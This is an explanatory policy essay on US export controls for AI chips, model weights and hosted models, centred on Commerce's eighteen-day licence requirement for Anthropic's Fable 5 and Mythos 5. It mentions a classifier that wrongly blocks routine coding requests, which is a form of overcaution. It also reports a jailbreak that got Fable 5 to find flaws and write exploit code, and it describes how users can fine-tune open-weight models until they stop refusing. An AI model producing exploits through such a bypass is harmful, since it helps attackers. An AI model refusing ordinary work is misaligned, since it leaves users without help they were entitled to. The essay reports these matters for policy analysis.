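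For now, the argument for keeping a lead has the better evidence, because Chinese demand for American chips suggests that Huawei is short of manufacturing capacity, not customers. That argument would weaken if Chinese factories began producing advanced chips in large numbers, and fixed limits in a statute would be slow to change. The evidence is also weaker for the five countries added in November than for China. Their buyers are not the target of the controls, and they may start buying from non-American suppliers to avoid the licence requirement, as allied satellite operators did after 1999.

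## Controls on AI models and access to them

The US government has also tried twice to control AI models themselves. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule that put the weights of the most powerful models on the Commerce list, but it never enforced the entry and deleted it in November 2026. In June 2026 the Commerce Department sent a letter telling Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that it needed a licence before any foreigner could use its two newest models. Commerce withdrew that requirement after 18 days.

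### A control on weights that BIS never enforced

A trained AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The AI Diffusion Rule created an export control entry for model weights, ECCN 4E091. According to the Japanese website Timewell, the entry applied to models trained with more than about 10²⁶ operations.

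A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens, the word fragments a model learns from. A model with a trillion weights would reach the limit after training on about 17 trillion tokens. Ten thousand H100 chips running at 40% of their top 8-bit speed would take about five months to do this training.

The limit was fairly easy to apply because a company's records show how much computation it used. But the amount of computation used to train a model doesn't directly measure what the model can do. Developers keep finding more efficient training methods, so a fixed limit would miss a dangerous model trained with less computation.

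The entry covered only closed weights, which a developer keeps to itself. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the entry's exemption for models whose weights anyone can download. A licence requirement would have achieved little for files that were already public. But the exemption also let a developer avoid the control on a new model by publishing its weights, which would spread the model further than any export sale.

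The entry also did not cover ordinary foreign customers. As the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, they use a closed model over the internet while its weights stay on the developer's servers. The entry would mainly have affected companies that wanted to move weights to data centres abroad or let foreign employees handle them.

The entry stayed in the published regulations until November 19, 2026, although Rozenshtein and others write as if it disappeared in 2025. BIS is taking comments on the November rule until January 19, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster. Without the entry, BIS can still send letters requiring a licence for unpublished weights.

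### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model but have different safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of partners in defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled experts.

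At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to have a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person anywhere, according to the text in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The law firm Spencer Fane, in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

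The letter left Americans free to use the models. But it took effect at once, covered foreigners living in the United States and threatened criminal penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its own foreign employees lost access too.

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Reuters, 2026). He did not explain what those users might do with the models. The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. They had used it to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

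The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said it could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic later tested other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, could write the same exploit code.

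Anthropic had an interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting it. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He said that such assessments were the job of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, S&P Global (2026) reported. According to Anthropic, researchers from the centre tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the centre's findings were a better argument for lifting the requirement than for imposing it.

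Politics makes the motive hard to judge. Earlier in the year the government had put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Rozenshtein notes that officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar hacking abilities. But Reuters' source close to Anthropic also said the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, which does not suggest a plan to block it.

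Lutnick loosened the requirement in two further letters:

| Letter | Licence requirement | What Commerce could still do |
|---|---|---|
| June 12 | Covers both models and all foreign persons | Keep it in force "until further notice" |
| June 26 | No longer covers Mythos 5 for listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Fable 5 stays restricted | Change the list "at any time" |
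| June 30 | Ends for both models | Bring it back if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments |

Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that in the final letter, dated June 26, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had committed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future models, and report malicious activity.

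Anthropic promised to give officials early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, to provide computing power and staff for joint research, and to tell officials about significant jailbreaks. With the government's help, it had already trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time.

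Fable 5 became available again worldwide on July 1, but Mythos 5 returned only for US organisations that the government had approved. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with officials on which other partners could have access, although no licence requirement remained.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

When someone in Paris sends Fable 5 a question, Anthropic's servers run the model and return an answer, but the user never receives the weights or source code. An is-informed letter can require a licence for an export, but it cannot change what counts as an export, so the legality of the June 12 letter depended partly on what, if anything, Anthropic was exporting.

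Rozenshtein considers three things that might count as an export. The model's weights fit the regulations best, but controlling them would affect only the foreign employees who handle them. The model's answers might count if they contained information needed to develop or use a controlled item, such as certain hacking tools. That could justify blocking dangerous answers, but banning every foreign user would also require showing that Anthropic's filters did not work. The broadest possibility is that access to the running model is itself an export.

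Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a blog essay from June 2026, argues that access to Fable is probably not an export. The deemed export rule applies only to a release, and BIS explained in 2016 that a release must reveal the technology. A brief look at an item, or the possibility of access alone, may therefore not be enough. BIS had also treated cloud computing as a service outside its regulations.

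The government's best reply is that a rival can use access to a model for distillation, sending it huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If enough answers let a competitor reproduce much of a model, access starts to resemble a slow release of the model's technology. The essay responds that BIS does not treat giving a foreigner object code (a compiled program) as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from it to the source code.

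Dilyn Loveless, an export lawyer, sets out the government's side in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. Export controls have long covered software and knowledge as well as goods, and on this view the government is prudent to stop a possible leak before settling the technical questions. That is a reason to act quickly, but it does not show that the regulations cover hosted access.

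The letter cited two legal bases, and both raised further problems. The first was a rule on military intelligence users from a set of countries that includes China, Russia and Venezuela, but the letter applied to foreigners from all countries. The second was the part of the 2018 Export Control Reform Act on emerging technologies, which allows interim controls. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used that power before.

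On June 18, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick whether he had followed the act's requirements for public notice and consultation with other departments. Their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), contained twelve questions about evidence, legal authority and the criteria for lifting the requirement. Kessler later confirmed that no interagency review had taken place and said an is-informed letter did not require one.

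The Harvard essay suggests that Anthropic might also have argued that its models were exempt as published software because so many people could use them. This is hard to reconcile with the main argument against the letter, which is that users never receive the model. If they never receive it, Anthropic has not published it to them.

Congress has considered settling the question by law. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, which Rozenshtein takes as a sign that existing controls did not cover foreign use of software hosted in the United States. The bill would keep the current definition of an export and create a separate category for remote access. According to Timewell, the House has passed the bill twice and the Senate has not acted either time. The November 2026 rule on chips left the question open.

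No court has settled the question either. The company Legion Legaltech sued on June 23, and Commerce ended the licence requirement a week later. In the encryption case brought by Daniel Bernstein, the government likewise changed its rules before the courts reached a final decision. Rozenshtein called the legal framework plausible on its face, while the Harvard essay called the directive's backing "novel and uncertain". The regulations' wording and BIS's past practice support the essay's view on hosted access, but Commerce has not withdrawn its own.

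### Copying and publishing

*The Crypto Wars Are Back*, a blog post by the software vendor Corgea, compares the June episode to the encryption disputes of the 1990s. It says the old controls "collapsed", which is not quite right because strong encryption remains on the Commerce list. The comparison also fits models with published weights much better than models customers use on a company's servers.

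Encryption programs were small. PGP's source code fitted in a book, and the program ran on an ordinary personal computer. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Printed as text, it would fill some 400 million pages, too many to take abroad on paper. But someone with a gigabit internet connection can copy it in a little over two hours.

Running the copy is harder, because a model of that size needs roughly the memory of a server with eight H200 chips. Unlike encryption controls, chip controls can therefore limit how many people a foreign company serves with a copied model, but they are much less able to stop someone from running one copy. Under the November rule, a data centre can rent several hundred H100s to a Chinese company before the licence requirement applies.

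A hosted model is easier to control than encryption was. The State Department could not retrieve PGP from people who had already downloaded it, but Anthropic cut off access to Fable 5 worldwide within hours because every user depended on its servers. The control was also more disruptive, because the company could not separate the users the Commerce Department was worried about from everyone else.

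Publishing the weights ends that power. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) explain in *Beyond the Binary* that developers cannot recall a released model and that users can bypass its built-in safeguards. A developer can delete the download page, but anyone who downloaded the model can keep a complete copy that works without contacting the developer. Users can leave out any classifier that screens requests, and they can train the model a little further until it stops refusing dangerous ones. If researchers find a serious jailbreak, the developer can publish a safer version, but nobody has to install it.

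*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that controls can still work after a model's weights are published, but only at the right chokepoints. One is the supply of chips and data centres that run large models, because few companies provide them. Another is the cloud companies that host open models for customers. Before publication, the government can also control the weights while the developer still has the only copy.

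A licence requirement for open models would force developers to check who was downloading them, and an analysis in Just Security, an online law journal, argues that this would destroy the open access that makes such models useful. The requirement would also do little about misuse inside the United States. Rules for hosting companies would not cover anyone who runs a model on their own machines.

Some officials still want to restrict open models, particularly Chinese ones. In August 2026, Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* described suggestions within the administration to impose export controls on them in retaliation for alleged distillation of American models. Export controls are poorly suited to that purpose, because the developers are outside the United States and have already published the weights. By September there were proposals to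 make companies liable for hosting Chinese models, according to Lawfare, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said sanctions were "on the table". Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations warned against broad restrictions.

### Foreign models

Critics of model controls point mainly to suppliers in China, whereas critics of the encryption controls could point to suppliers in dozens of countries. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) describes how Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot offer cheaper models that customers can run and modify themselves.

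That supply depends partly on the Chinese government. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for both encouraging open source and ensuring "security and controllability". Webster concludes that the government has not decided how to balance the two. If it restricted new releases, copies already downloaded would remain in use but gradually fall behind.

Michael Aaron Cody's *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that the reversal showed how hard the June restriction was to sustain while comparable capabilities were available elsewhere. Anthropic's tests support this for the flaws in the Amazon report, which Kimi K2.7 could also find. The tests do not show that a foreign model matched Mythos 5, which Anthropic said was better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws. Barbara McNamara of the NSA made a similar distinction about foreign encryption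 in 1999.

Foreign availability was therefore a good objection to the letter's stated trigger, but a weaker one to controlling the most capable models. The weaker objection will get stronger if open models keep catching up, which Özcan and colleagues thought was happening quickly in 2025.

A control can also push customers towards foreign suppliers, even those with worse products. CEPA, a Washington think tank, says the shutdown hurt cyber defenders and angered Europeans while Chinese competitors gained ground. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch" and said the European Union needed its own AI. Satellite makers had reacted similarly to the see-through rule. The eighteen-day shutdown was too short to produce an AI equivalent of the "ITAR-free" satellite, though,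 and European complaints are not yet evidence of lost sales.

The same concern applies to American open models. Many governments, universities and start-ups cannot afford to train a large model, so they build on a published one. If the United States stopped its developers from publishing models, these users would probably turn to Chinese ones, according to another analysis in Just Security.

### Free speech and licences for weights

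In *Junger*, the appeals court treated source code as speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas. This argument is harder to make for model weights, because people don't read them to learn what their author thinks. In that respect, weights are more like object code. But researchers do publish weights so that others can study and build on them, and what a model writes is plainly language.

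*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) accepts that it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections. When officials must approve speech in advance, courts generally expect clear standards, short deadlines and prompt judicial review, as the withdrawn *Bernstein* opinion did. Under those standards, an official would have to name the danger in a model and decide within a fixed time, and a judge could check the decision.

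Such protections would also limit the harm if officials were mistaken or acted for political reasons, whatever the courts decided about model weights. They would make urgent action harder, although a law could allow a brief emergency order followed by a hearing. The June 12 letter had neither published criteria nor a deadline.

A separate speech argument concerns what users receive. The emergency powers law behind many sanctions bars the President from restricting "informational materials", and Legion Legaltech argued that Fable 5 and its answers qualify. The 2018 export control act has no such limit, which may be one reason Commerce relied on that act.

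### Who gets the weaker version

In the 1990s, American companies often sold everyone the weak encryption they were allowed to export. Anthropic's new classifier has a similar effect, because it applies to Americans and foreigners alike. Anthropic says the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Users then see a notice that Fable 5 has blocked the request, and the older Opus 4.8 model answers instead.

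This harms users less than weak encryption did, because a programmer can see when Fable 5 has refused a task, while a company with a 40-bit key might not have known that a thief could read its messages. But a refusal can also weaken security, since defenders look for the same flaws as attackers, and a flaw that a defender does not find stays open.

The weaker version should also be easier to remove. Export-grade encryption survived for 15 years after the rules changed because it was built into software on other people's servers. Anthropic runs the classifier itself, so it can adjust or remove it for every user at once. It might ask the government first, though, because it has committed to work with officials on standards for its models.

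### A framework outsiders have not seen

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary system for advanced models. Developers could give the government access up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who would get a model early. Officials had 60 days to develop a classified process for deciding which models the system would cover. The order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

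The system soon looked less voluntary. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that on June 26, the day Lutnick partly restored Mythos 5, Anthropic's main competitor, OpenAI, released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners. The government had asked OpenAI to limit the release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said this was not "quite the process that we think is optimal". In July, a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next company come forward, and Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

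By mid-October the administration had not published the resulting framework. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls it a de facto licensing system and says it is unclear which models it covers, who has seen it and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could matter to allies whose institutes test models for dangerous abilities.

Secrecy makes such an arrangement hard to assess. The public knows the terms of the June letters mainly because journalists obtained copies, and Spencer Fane notes that the detailed terms of Anthropic's commitments remain undisclosed. A rival developer therefore cannot tell whether it would have to make the same commitments. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained in July that the administration was making major policy through private letters instead of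 rules that apply equally to everyone.

It is also difficult to contest. The final letter gave Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal if Commerce changed its mind. Customers, who had lost a service they were paying for, had no part in the talks. A company can sue over a licence requirement, but it has less to challenge in court if it agreed to terms under threat of such a requirement. Anthropic has said it wants the government to be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

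The encryption rule of January 2000 also made exports easier in exchange for continued reviews and reports. But BIS published the terms, applied them to every company and later removed some by rule as they became unnecessary. Anthropic's commitments have no published end date, and neither the company nor the government has to announce changes to them. Commerce's licence requirement for the two models ended on June 30, but the arrangement that replaced it could continue for as long as Anthropic has reason to fear another letter.
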